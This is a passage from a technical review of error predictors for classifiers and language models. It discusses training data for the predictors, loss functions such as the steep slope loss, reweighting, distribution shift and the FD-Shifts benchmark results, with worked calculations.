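Errors on training images also differ in kind from errors on new ones. Suppose a network is right on 70% of new photographs of cats seen from behind, but has memorised the labels of almost all such photographs in its training set. A predictor fitted to the training set learns that "cat" is nearly always right for these pictures. TCP doesn't help much, because it is close to 1 for almost all of them. The few remaining errors are probably on images the network couldn't fit, such as those with a wrong label. Learning to recognise these does little to help the predictor spot errors on new photographs of cats seen from behind.

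Held-out images avoid this problem. If the base model trains on 40,000 images and is 92% accurate on the other 10,000, the predictor can learn from 800 errors of the kind the base model will make in use. But the base model then has fewer images to train on. Setting aside images for the probes lowered the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' base model on CIFAR-10 by about 2.1 percentage points. That is about 210 extra errors per 10,000 images, and the predictor has to catch at least that many to make up for the loss.

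### Training images against held-out images

Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet once on the base model's training images and once on a validation set made up of 10% of the data. The table gives AUPR-Error in percent.

| Data | Base model | Predictor trained on training set | Predictor trained on validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | perceptron with one hidden layer | 57.34 | 33.41 |
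| MNIST | small convolutional network | 43.94 | 34.22 |
| SVHN | small convolutional network | 50.72 | 47.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 49.94 | 48.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 73.68 | 73.85 |
| CamVid | SegNet | 50.28 | 50.15 |

On MNIST, error predictors trained on the validation set did far worse than those trained on the training set. The base models were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so each made fewer than 180 errors on the 6,000 validation images. The training set is nine times larger, so at similar accuracy it provides about nine times as many errors.

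CIFAR-100 is the exception because the base model had memorised much of its training set. It was right on 95.56% of the 45,000 training images but only 65.96% of the 5,000 validation images, which left about 2,000 training errors and 1,700 validation errors. The validation errors were also more representative. Even so, the gain was only 0.17 points, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

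Corbière and colleagues suggest that held-out data could help where the base model's test accuracy is low or moderate. The CIFAR-100 result is consistent with that, but the two predictors differ in both the kind of error and the number of images they were trained on. A third predictor, trained on a random 5,000 of the training images, would have shown how much each difference matters.

### The steep slope loss on ImageNet

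In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) studied the problem on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. Their main base model was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 83.90% accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. The predictor started as a copy of this network with a single linear output in place of the class scores. They trained it on the base model's training images with four different losses.

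| Loss | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.02% | 99.99% | 51.62% |
| Focal loss | 1.35% | 99.15% | 52.38% |
| Squared error on TCP | 0.00% | 99.73% | 60.14% |
| Steep slope loss | 38.27% | 87.52% | 73.68% |

Predictors trained with the first three losses accepted nearly every wrong output. Luo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because correct outputs dominate the training data and errors on complex images are hard to tell from correct ones.

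Their own loss works on z, the predictor's raw output, which should be large and positive for right outputs and large and negative for wrong ones. It first squeezes z into the range from −1 to 1 with s = z/(1 + |z|). The loss is then

exp(−α⁺s) − exp(−α⁺) for a right output, and

exp(α⁻s) − exp(−α⁻) for a wrong one.

The published formula has the opposite signs in front of z, which would train the scores in the wrong direction. Each curve falls to 0 as z moves to the correct side, and the constants α⁺ and α⁻ set how steep it is. For the ViT predictor, α⁺ was 1 and α⁻ was 3. The loss is then at most e − 1/e, or about 2.4, when the predictor rejects a correct output, and at most e³ − 1/e³, or about 20, when it accepts a wrong one. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few extreme examples can dominate it.

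The steep slope loss favours the same ranking as cross-entropy. If r is the chance that an output is right, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

s = ln[α⁺r / (α⁻(1 − r))] / (α⁺ + α⁻)

wherever this lies between −1 and 1. The score rises with r, as it does under cross-entropy, but it changes sign at r = 0.75 instead of 0.5. A predictor trained this way should therefore catch more errors at the default cut-off even if it ranks outputs no better.

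For the same reason, the share of errors caught is a poor way to compare the losses. With TCP, Luo and colleagues counted an error as caught only if its score was at most 1/K, or 0.001 for 1,000 classes, so the 0.00% is hardly surprising. A predictor can also catch few errors at a given cut-off and still rank predictions well. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence caught only 6.66% of the errors at a cut-off of 0.5, but its AUROC was 91.53%. On MNIST, the steep slope predictor itself caught none, but its AUROC was 98.83%.

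The steep slope loss still has clearly the best AUROC of the four on ImageNet, but the differences almost disappear on the smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, the steep slope loss scored 92.22% and TCP scored 92.12%. The two were level on AUROC on MNIST, although TCP had the better AUPR-Error (45.89% against 40.86%).

### What the ImageNet results leave out

Luo and colleagues' ImageNet table has no row for softmax confidence. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) report comparable figures in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a study of 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 88.5% for ViT-L/16-384, a larger relative of ViT-B/16. Its AUROC was above 87.7% for 18 vision transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, two of them small models. Cattelan and Silva tested a ViT-B/16 that had been trained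 differently. Its softmax confidence had a normalised AURC of 0.157, better than the 0.184 for VGG16.

Neither source reports the AUROC of softmax confidence on the exact network that Luo and colleagues used, but it was very likely in the 80s. If so, the steep slope predictor, at 73.68%, did much worse than a score that needs no training. When the predictor's threshold was set to accept 95% of correct outputs, it also accepted 80% of the errors.

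The second weakness is that the steep slope predictor's AUPR-Error, 10.26%, is worse than random. The base model is wrong on 16.1% of the images, so random scores would give an AUPR-Error of about 16.1%. The predictor's AUROC, however, is far better than random, and across the four losses AUPR-Error falls as AUROC rises. Luo and colleagues explain this by the share of errors each predictor accepts, but that share depends on a cut-off, while AUPR-Error depends only on the ranking.

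More likely, the calculation flagged outputs in the wrong order, starting with the most trusted. In that order, a perfect predictor would have an AUPR-Error of 8.5%, and one with an AUROC of 73.68% would have roughly 10%, depending on the shape of its curve. The AUPR-Success figures, which treat correct outputs as the ones to find, rise with AUROC as expected. The AUROC is therefore probably sound, but the AUPR-Error on ImageNet is best ignored. The same applies to the results of Qu and colleagues, who later raised the steep slope predictor's AUROC to 78.60% and reported an AUPR-Error of 10.33%.

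It is still odd that cross-entropy did no better than guessing, because the predictor began as a copy of the base model and so had all the information that softmax confidence uses. Luo and colleagues trained it for only one pass at a low learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They had tuned these settings for cross-entropy and focal loss, but one pass may have been too short. The gradients reaching the copied network were about twice as large with the steep slope loss as with cross-entropy (0.0149 against 0.0068), which would speed up learning. Gradient size can't be the full explanation, since TCP had the smallest gradients and still beat cross-entropy.

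### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest response to scarce errors is to make each one count for more. If every error has weight w in the cross-entropy loss and every right output has weight 1, the optimal score changes from r to

c = r / (r + w(1 − r))

With w = 9, an output that is right 90% of the time gets a score of 0.5. The score c still rises with r, so the ideal ranking is the same for any w. Reweighting makes the scores miscalibrated, since 0.5 no longer means an even chance of being right, but someone who knows w can convert them back.

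Luo and colleagues tried this on ImageNet. With a weight of 20, the predictor caught 99.52% of the errors, up from 0.02%, but it accepted only 0.26% of the correct outputs. The AUROC stayed between 50.8% and 52.1% for every weight. Moving the cut-off would have had the same effect without retraining.

The weights also give a rough estimate of the number of errors. If a predictor gives all outputs about the same score, it switches from accepting them to rejecting them when the total weight of the errors equals that of the correct outputs. This happened at an error weight of about 10, which suggests that around one training output in 11 was wrong, or over 100,000 in total. If so, the predictors on ImageNet had plenty of errors to learn from, and their failure has more to do with how they were trained or the kind of errors they saw than with the number of errors.

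A more elaborate scheme, the class-balanced loss, seemed to do better. It raised the AUROC of cross-entropy to 65.56% and that of focal loss to 69.52%. It weights a class with n examples in proportion to 1/(1 − βⁿ), and Luo and colleagues set β to 0.999. At that setting, the weight is almost exactly 1 for any class with more than 10,000 examples, so right and wrong outputs had practically equal weights. The 14-point gain for cross-entropy must have come from some other difference in the training, which is another reason to doubt that 51.62% is the highest AUROC cross-entropy can reach.

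Resampling puts more errors into each training batch, usually by repeating them. In theory it leads to the same ranking as reweighting, but in practice results vary widely. Singh and colleagues' raga predictor improved greatly with error-rich batches. But when Qu and colleagues applied both techniques to ConfidNet on MNIST, AUPR-Error fell from 45.89% to 33.57% with resampling and to 31.67% with reweighting. On CIFAR-10 neither technique changed it by more than 0.2 points. The raga classifier made errors far more often than the MNIST network, which was over 99% accurate. Repeating a few errors many times probably just makes the predictor memorise them.

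Qu and colleagues' own method varies the share of errors during training. At each step it computes a trial update of the predictor's weights φ on an ordinary batch, where L₁ is the loss on that batch and a is a step size:

φ′ = φ − a∇L₁(φ)

The method then measures the loss L₂ of the trial weights φ′ on a second batch, in which the share of errors is drawn at random between 0 and 100%. The real update changes φ to lower L₁(φ) + L₂(φ′), so it favours changes that still help when errors are more or less common. This requires extra computation because the gradient has to pass through the trial update. With the TCP target, AUPR-Error rose from 45.89% to 46.71% on MNIST and from 49.94% to 50.27% on CIFAR-10. The gains are small, perhaps because the method only rearranges errors the base model has already made on its training images.

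### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting collects errors on unseen data without permanently giving up any training data. An engineer splits 50,000 labelled images into five equal parts and trains five models, each on a different four of the parts. Each model then labels the 10,000 images it hasn't seen. If the models are 92% accurate, this produces 4,000 errors, compared with 50 on the memorised training set and 800 from a single held-out fifth. The final base model trains on all 50,000 images.

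This requires training the model six times instead of once, which takes little compute for a table of patient records but too much for a large network. The errors also come from five stand-ins rather than the model in use. Each stand-in is trained on less data, so it makes somewhat more errors, and two networks trained separately can fail on different images.

Cross-fitting is harder for predictors that use activations than for those that take the image or the class probabilities as input. Unit 37 in one network has no particular relation to unit 37 in another, so activations from the five models can't go into one training set. Class probabilities can be combined, though the stand-ins' probabilities may be spread differently from the final model's. A small held-out set can be used to check the finished predictor and choose its cut-off.

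Artificially produced errors are another source of training examples, with the drawback that they may not resemble natural ones.

### Softer targets

Graded targets such as true class probability (TCP), the probability a model assigns to the correct class, can give an error predictor more to learn from than right-or-wrong labels. TCP needs no extra labels, but it varies much less across training examples once the model has memorised them.

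For language models, a graded target can come from repeated sampling. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a way to train a model to express its confidence in words. The model answers each question ten times, and how much the answers differ in meaning determines which of five confidence levels the question gets. The training set pairs each of 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with 40 sentences that express the appropriate level. This requires the model to generate 2,000 answers, but nobody has to grade them.

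However, agreement is only a proxy for correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its training target is the highest confidence level, and these confident errors are the most important ones for a predictor to catch. Grading a few hundred answers could show how often this happens.

### How many graded answers language models need

Errors are much easier to collect from language models. A classifier has usually trained on its labelled images, whereas a language model trains mostly on ordinary text. A new set of questions is therefore held out without reducing the base model's training data, unless the questions have leaked into that data. Language models also fail often on hard tasks. Qwen3-4B failed 60% of the programming tasks in Di Cicco's experiment, and software could grade every attempt. Sampling several answers to one question produces still more errors, though they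 are less varied than errors on different questions.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that training on a thousand graded answers was enough to outperform baseline methods. Good results required training through the model's own features, which they did with LoRA, a technique that adds small trainable matrices to a network and freezes the original weights. They also found that many models can estimate both their own uncertainty and that of other models. Answers graded for one model may therefore remain partly useful after a hospital replaces that model. Xiao and colleagues' later success with a predictor shared among eight models is consistent with this.

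Simpler predictors need fewer labels. Di Cicco trained a linear probe on fewer than 444 graded attempts. Cattelan and Silva repaired the softmax confidence of image classifiers by fitting one number. Their method kept 99% of its average gain when they cut the tuning set to 1,000 images, while a rival method that fits two numbers kept 94%.

For training an error predictor, the number of errors matters more than the number of graded answers. A thousand answers include about 400 errors if the model is 60% accurate, but only about 10 if it is 99% accurate. Collecting 400 errors from the more accurate model would mean grading about 40,000 answers. An engineer can avoid most of that work by grading harder questions, which the model gets wrong more often, but the predictor is then trained on different questions from those it will be used on.

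## What distribution shift changes for an error predictor

A new scanner, a different group of patients or a harder set of questions can give an error predictor inputs unlike its training data. Whether its forecasts remain accurate depends on what has changed. Suppose the base model is frozen, so it gives the same output for any given input before and after the shift.

### When only the mix of inputs changes

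Rabanser and Papernot write the chance that the base model h is right on an input x as

r(x) = Pr(h(x) = Y | X = x)

where Y is the correct class. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, define *covariate shift* as a change in how common the inputs are that leaves the probability of each correct class given the input unchanged. With a frozen base model, h(x) is one fixed class and r(x) is the probability that this class is correct, so r(x) doesn't change either. A hospital may start to see older patients, but a scan with a 90% chance of a right diagnosis keeps that chance.

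The base model's error rate can still rise, because inputs with a low r(x) may become more common. But an error predictor that output r(x) exactly for every possible input would need no adjustment, because it would still rank outputs in the best possible order and its scores would still be calibrated. Real predictors fall short because they have learned r(x) only where they had training data, and because most use a summary of the input, such as softmax confidence or the activations of one layer.

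A predictor has to extrapolate when it meets inputs unlike any in its training data. Suppose every labelled scan was either a sharp one from machine A, which the base model got right, or a blurred one from machine B, which it got wrong. "Trust sharp scans" and "trust machine A" fit these labels equally well. Then the hospital repairs machine B, and machine A starts producing blurred scans. If blur caused the errors, the first rule is now always right and the second always wrong. Neither the old labels nor any number of unlabelled new scans can show which rule is correct. This example is adapted from one by Johansson and colleagues, who use it to show that without overlap between old and new inputs, or some further assumption, no method is guaranteed to adapt correctly. A few sharp scans from machine B in the training data would have shown which rule to use.

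### When the predictor uses a summary

Take an error predictor that knows only whether the base model's confidence is high. High-confidence outputs are right 98% of the time on sharp images and 60% of the time on blurred ones, and both kinds of image get high confidence equally often. (The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is this text's own.) If 1% of the training images are blurred, the chance that a high-confidence output is right is

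0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.976

If half the images in use are blurred, it is

0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.79

The chance of error has stayed the same for every image, yet 21% of high-confidence outputs are now wrong, up from 2.4%. The increase is smaller if blur also lowers the base model's confidence. If blurred images got high confidence half as often as sharp ones, they would make up a third of the high-confidence outputs in use, and 15% of all high-confidence outputs would be wrong.

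Johansson and colleagues give the general formula for the correct class, which also applies to the failure label. Let z = φ(x) be the summary. The chance of being right given z is the average of r(x) over all inputs with that summary, weighted by how common each input is, so changing the mix of inputs can change the average. They note that covariate shift in x carries over to z for every possible change of mix only if φ is invertible, meaning that the summary determines the whole input. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) instead uses sufficiency, a condition that every invertible summary meets. For an error predictor, it is enough that all inputs with the same summary have the same r(x), because the average is then the same whatever the weights. In the example, adding a reliable measure of blur to the summary would achieve this.

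Without such a measure, no single number is right for both mixes. A predictor that scored high-confidence outputs at 88% would be off by about nine points on each. This is one possible explanation for a result in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which compared calibration methods on eight image tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners and new locations. Improving calibration on the shifted data often made it worse on familiar data.

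### When the chance of error itself changes

Other shifts change r(x). *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) defines *label shift* as a change in how common each class is, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose patients with disease A are four times as likely to produce a certain scan as patients with disease B. If the two diseases are equally common, a diagnosis of A from that scan has an 80% chance of being right. At a clinic where B is four times as common as A, the chance is 50%.

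New classes can have the same effect. Suppose the base model is right on 90% of scans with a certain appearance, and then a new disease produces scans that look the same. If a third of the scans with that appearance now come from patients with the new disease, which the base model can't name, its accuracy on scans with that appearance falls to 60%. If the new disease's scans look like nothing in the training data, the predictor has to extrapolate instead.

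The correct answer can also change while the input stays the same. A language model that correctly names a country's prime minister may be wrong after an election. An error predictor whose only inputs are the question and the answer can't detect such a change, however well it learned the old r(x). It needs new labels or outside information, such as how common each disease is at the new clinic.

Real shifts often mix these kinds. Four of the eight tasks in the 2025 calibration study combine a change in class frequencies with another change, such as a new scanner or location. Jaeger and colleagues use "covariate shift" more loosely, for any shift in which the images still belong to the training classes. Scans from another clinic meet this definition even if the clinic sees far more of one disease, so r(x) may differ there.

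### Attributing a rise in errors

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a method for separating these effects after a shift has occurred. One of the paper's test models predicts whether people have a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. To explain such a drop, the method constructs a shared distribution of inputs that are reasonably common in both places. If p and q are the old and new densities of an input, its shared density is proportional to pq/(p + q).

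The method then moves from the old data to the new in three steps and measures the change in average loss at each. It first shifts from the old mix of inputs to the shared mix, which measures the effect of inputs that were already familiar but hard. It then keeps the shared mix and replaces the old relationship between inputs and labels with the new one. Finally, it shifts from the shared mix to the new mix, which measures the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in training. The three changes add up to the total drop in performance.

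The table applies this to the high-confidence outputs in the blur example, whose error rate rose by 18.6 percentage points. (The application is this text's own.)

| Description of each input | Familiar but hard inputs | Changed chance of error | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, and whether the image is blurred | 0.7 | 0 | 17.9 |
| Confidence alone | 0 | 18.6 | 0 |

The whole rise comes from the mix when the description includes blur, but looks like a change in what high confidence means when blur is left out. Cai and colleagues allow any set of features as the description, so an engineer could run the analysis once with facts about the images and once with the features that the error predictor uses. A large middle term in only the second analysis would mean that the features omit something that matters. The method needs some labelled examples from the new setting, and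 Cai and colleagues warn that the split between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

### Ranking, calibration and the cut-off

A shift can make a hospital's cut-off unsuitable without affecting how well the predictor ranks outputs. Suppose that, at the chosen cut-off, the predictor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct outputs. If the base model's error rate is 5%, the hospital accepts 20% of the errors (1% of all outputs) and 90% of the correct outputs (85.5% of all outputs). About 1.2% of the accepted outputs are therefore wrong (1/86.5). The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

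| Base model's error rate | Errors caught | Outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 80% | 62% | 12.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 74% | 27.0% |

In the second row, the predictor separates errors from correct outputs as well as it does in the first. If the same is true at every other cut-off, its AUROC hasn't changed. But the share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong is now 11 times as high. To bring that share back to 1.2% without flagging more correct outputs, the predictor would have to catch 98.4% of the errors.

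Calibration fails along with the cut-off. Suppose the predictor was calibrated at the 5% error rate and gives an output a score of 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of being right. At that error rate, the odds of being right were 19 to 1 for an average output and 9 to 1 for this one, so the score was mild evidence of an error. At a 40% error rate, the average odds are only 1.5 to 1, and the same evidence lowers them to 1.5 × 9/19, or about 0.71 to 1, which is a 42% chance of being right.

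In the third row, the predictor also misses more errors at the same false-alarm rate, so its ranking has got worse. This is the most serious loss, because rescaling the scores or moving the cut-off can't restore the ranking. It may also be hard to notice, because the share of outputs accepted rises from 62% to 74%, and without labels the hospital might take this for an improvement.

In some medical studies, a model still ranked patients well after a distribution shift, but its old cut-off no longer worked. These models score the risk of disease rather than of error, but the cut-off works in the same way. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) tested a breast-cancer detector on scanners it had not met in training. Its AUROC was largely preserved, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity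 shifted substantially. For one scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.295. The researchers then matched the distribution of the new scores to that of the old ones, without using any labels, and the figure rose to 0.651. Such matching keeps the scores in the same order, so the detector must already have ranked the images well.

In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, cut-offs set to find 90% of the relevant cases in one dataset similarly found between 74% and 97% in the others. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the detector's AUROC was 0.98 both on past records and in live use, but its initial cut-offs resulted in 11.3% and 12.3% of women being recalled at two screening services. Both rates were above target, and the researchers had to reset the cut-offs.

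Matching distributions would be risky for an error predictor because a base model's error rate can jump, whereas cancer was about equally rare on all the scanners, at roughly 2% of the images. In the hospital example, matching would raise the acceptance rate back to 86.5% even when only 60% of the outputs are right, so more than 30% of the accepted outputs would be wrong.

Rabanser and Papernot note that distribution shift typically harms ranking and calibration together. AUROC alone can mislead under shift, because it depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the predictor. For example, a predictor that only detects blur, applied to the high-confidence outputs of the earlier example, has an AUROC of 0.58 when 1% of the images are blurred and 0.79 when half are. Combining groups of inputs can also lower AUROC. Suppose right and wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.7 on sharp images, and 0.6 and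 0.4 on blurred ones. The ranking is perfect within each group, but right outputs on blurred images score below wrong ones on sharp images. If all four kinds of output are equally common, the combined AUROC is 0.75.

### The shared-encoder argument

Many error predictors use the base model's own features, meaning the activations that its encoder computes. There is an argument that such predictors will fail on exactly the inputs that mislead the base model:

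1. Training allows the base model to discard information that doesn't help it tell the training classes apart.
2. A damaged or unfamiliar input can therefore have the same features as a familiar one.
3. The base model computes its output from these features, so it gives the unusual input the same answer as the familiar one, with the same confidence, and that answer may be wrong.
4. An error predictor that uses only these features has to give both inputs the same score.
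5. If the familiar input scores high, the hospital accepts the error.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) supports the first premise, explaining that classifiers can discard much of their input because relying on misleading patterns may improve their performance on the training data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes the second step, *feature collapse*, in which an unconstrained network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same place, so a confidence score based on closeness to the training data is high for both. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects this to *neural collapse*, the tendency of trained networks to give all inputs of one class similar or identical features.

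If the features are identical, the third and fourth premises are certain. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore calls it impossible to detect collapsed inputs from high-level features. If the features are only close, a predictor could in principle detect the small difference. The argument does not settle how often real damage causes an exact or near-exact collapse, which is an empirical question.

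Collapse is also often harmless. If a blurred cat has the same features as a sharp cat, the base model answers "cat" for both and is right. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) describes ignoring irrelevant details as one of the strengths of classifiers. Collapse matters for an error predictor only when inputs with the same features have different chances of error, which makes it a special case of the summary problem, with the encoder as φ.

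Distribution shift doesn't affect all error predictors equally. Chen and colleagues' probes use earlier layers, which may retain more information about the image. ConfidNet fine-tunes a copy of the encoder, which can develop its own features. But it learns them from the same images as the base model, and if those are all sharp, its training doesn't reward it for keeping information about blur.

The main reply to the argument is that features may change with the damage even when the answer doesn't. With 512 activations and ten class scores, for example, the activations can vary in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score, and an error predictor can use that variation. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* offers some support, because it estimated how common each pattern of deep-layer activations is, without extra training to prevent collapse, and found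 that these estimates gave uncertainty about as well calibrated as that from established methods that need more computation.

Even if the features contain the information needed to predict errors on blurred images, a predictor trained on sharp images may not learn to use it. If the features of sharp images hardly vary in some direction, their failure labels give little evidence about how a change in that direction relates to errors. The predictor may then give that direction almost no weight, or a weight with the wrong sign, and miss the errors on blurred images. The result would look the same as if the information were missing, but the cause would be extrapolation.

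*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a simple check for feature collapse, in which a model gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. The check measures how dense the training features are around each input's features. If the densities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, there is no collapse between them. Overlap doesn't prove collapse, because different features can have the same density. The check also measures only whether inputs are unfamiliar, not whether the model's outputs on them are wrong.

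A more direct test would keep the base model frozen, collect blurred images to which it assigns high confidence, and label its outputs on them as right or wrong. An engineer could then train a new error predictor on some of these images, using the same features as the original predictor, and compare how well the two rank the remaining outputs by likelihood of error. If the new predictor ranks them well and the original doesn't, the features contain the information needed to predict the errors, and the original failed to extrapolate. If the new one also fails, but a predictor trained on the images themselves succeeds, the encoder has probably discarded that information, and the shared-encoder argument is right about blur. If all three fail, the errors may be unpredictable even from the image, or there may be too few labels to learn from. The argument doesn't apply if the original predictor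 ranks the outputs well.

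## Tests on corrupted and shifted images

Jaeger and colleagues measured how much distribution shift harms error predictors for image classifiers. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, compares confidence scores from four research fields: error detection, outlier detection, uncertainty estimation and selective classification, which studies when a classifier should withhold its output.

FD-Shifts has six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras), CAMELYON (tissue slides that may contain tumours) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into broad categories such as garments). For corruption shift, the researchers damaged the CIFAR test images in 15 ways, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths. For sub-class shift, they used wildlife photographs from new locations, slides from another hospital, and unseen varieties of the broad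 classes in BREEDS and CIFAR-100. For new-class shift, they used images from a different dataset or from classes held out of training.

The base models were convolutional networks: a small one for SVHN, VGG-13 for the CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 for the rest. The researchers also tested some of the scores, but not ConfidNet, on a vision transformer. They trained ConfidNet in both stages, including the fine-tuning that Bernhardt and colleagues had left out.

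### ConfidNet before and after the shift

The table gives AURC (lower is better) for the convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000.

| Data | Test images | Softmax confidence | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | in-distribution | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | in-distribution | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 |
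| iWildCam | in-distribution | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| iWildCam | sub-class shift | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 |
| CAMELYON | in-distribution | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |
| CAMELYON | sub-class shift | 143 | 151 | 132 |
| BREEDS | in-distribution | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 |
| BREEDS | sub-class shift | 175 | 173 | 176 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method beats the softmax baselines across the whole range. They count both plain softmax confidence and the version averaged over dropout runs as baselines, so a method has to beat the better of the two on each dataset. The conclusion is correct as stated, but plain softmax confidence doesn't beat ConfidNet across the range either. ConfidNet has the lower AURC on CIFAR-10 and CAMELYON, both before and after the shift, and it was the best of all 12 scores on the shifted CAMELYON tissue slides. The two are nearly equal on BREEDS, and ConfidNet is far behind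 only on iWildCam.

The iWildCam result is weak evidence about the effect of shift, because ConfidNet already did badly on photographs from familiar locations. When the locations changed, its base model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.0%, but ConfidNet's AUROC rose from 70.8% to 77.9%. Softmax confidence's AUROC rose from 89.1% to 90.3%. It isn't clear why ConfidNet does so badly on this dataset. It had only five passes through the training images, plus three of fine-tuning, compared with 200 and 20 on the CIFAR sets, but it did well on CAMELYON with even fewer passes.

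CAMELYON is more informative about the effect of shift. On familiar slides, ConfidNet's AUROC was 95.6%, 6.4 points above that of the base model's softmax confidence. On slides from the other hospital, it was 73.6% and the lead shrank to 2.4 points, so most of what ConfidNet had learned beyond the base model's confidence didn't carry over. The remaining lead may be partly due to chance, since results on this dataset varied so much that the researchers averaged ten runs instead of the usual five.

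On CIFAR-10, by contrast, corruption slightly widened ConfidNet's lead in AUROC, from 0.5 to 1.3 points, although both scores ranked outputs much worse than on uncorrupted images.

The CIFAR-100 rows are unfair to ConfidNet because its base model was less accurate. For each score, the researchers used a small validation set to decide whether to train the base model with dropout. They chose a network without dropout for softmax confidence (75.1% accurate) and one with dropout for ConfidNet (73.3% accurate). In a separate test of numerical precision, softmax confidence had an AURC of 77.4 on what appears to be the dropout network, so ConfidNet's 72.7 is an improvement on that model. On corrupted images, the entropy of the dropout network's probabilities scored 308, against 290 for ConfidNet. Softmax confidence would probably have scored close to 308 too, because it and entropy had almost the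 same score on clean images. The iWildCam base models also differed, but correcting for this hardly matters, since softmax confidence scored 69.0 on what appears to be ConfidNet's network.

In their tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out the base model's errors on familiar images, so they tested only whether correct outputs received higher confidence than outputs on the new classes. ConfidNet's AURC was usually within 4% of softmax confidence's, except when a CIFAR-100 classifier also received photographs from TinyImageNet. There, ConfidNet's AURC was 285 and softmax confidence's was 321. Entropy computed from ConfidNet's network reached 289, so nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the base model. The best AURC in this test, 270, came from using the highest raw class score as the confidence measure.

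### Better ranking, more errors

ConfidNet has a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout but a worse AURC in all four CIFAR rows, including the corrupted ones. The next table gives the figures in percent.

| Test images | Accuracy, ConfidNet's base model | Accuracy, dropout averaging | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUROC, dropout averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 72.8 | 75.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
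| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 44.9 | 48.8 | 84.6 | 82.1 |

A short calculation shows how much the accuracy matters. If a base model has error rate e and the predictor ranks every right output above every wrong one, then over many outputs

AURC = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

On clean CIFAR-100 images, this gives about 39 (times 1,000) for ConfidNet's base model and 33 for the averaged classifier. The gap of about 6 is as large as the actual gap between 72.7 and 67.0, so the difference in accuracy is enough to explain the whole reversal.

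The extra accuracy more likely comes from averaging 50 runs per image than from the effect of dropout on training. Jaeger and colleagues attribute it to the training effect, but ConfidNet's base model was also trained with dropout. Averaging helps more on corrupted images, where it raises accuracy by up to 3.9 points. A hospital able to run the model 50 times on every scan could use the averaged diagnoses and train an error predictor on the remaining mistakes, but the benchmark doesn't include that combination.

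Dropout had a worse AURC than plain softmax confidence on the slides from the other hospital. With the vision transformer it was far worse, at 304 compared with 62.5, because the dropout version's accuracy fell to 60.5% while the plain version's was 83.4%. The two versions were trained with different learning rates, so dropout may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

### A rounding fault in softmax confidence

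While saving disk space, Jaeger and colleagues discovered that softmax confidence ranks outputs worse when the computer stores numbers with fewer digits. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. With two classes, a gap of 18 between the raw scores gives a confidence of about 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and a gap of 25 gives about 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. In 32 bits, both round to exactly 1, so the two outputs tie even though their raw scores differ.

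Using 32-bit precision mostly did not affect the convolutional networks, but it badly degraded the results of the vision transformer, which was more confident. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected about 82% of the transformer's outputs, and the AUROC of its softmax confidence was 85.9% at 32 bits and 94.9% at 64 bits. On BREEDS, the AUROC was 88.9% at 32 bits and 94.4% at 64 bits.

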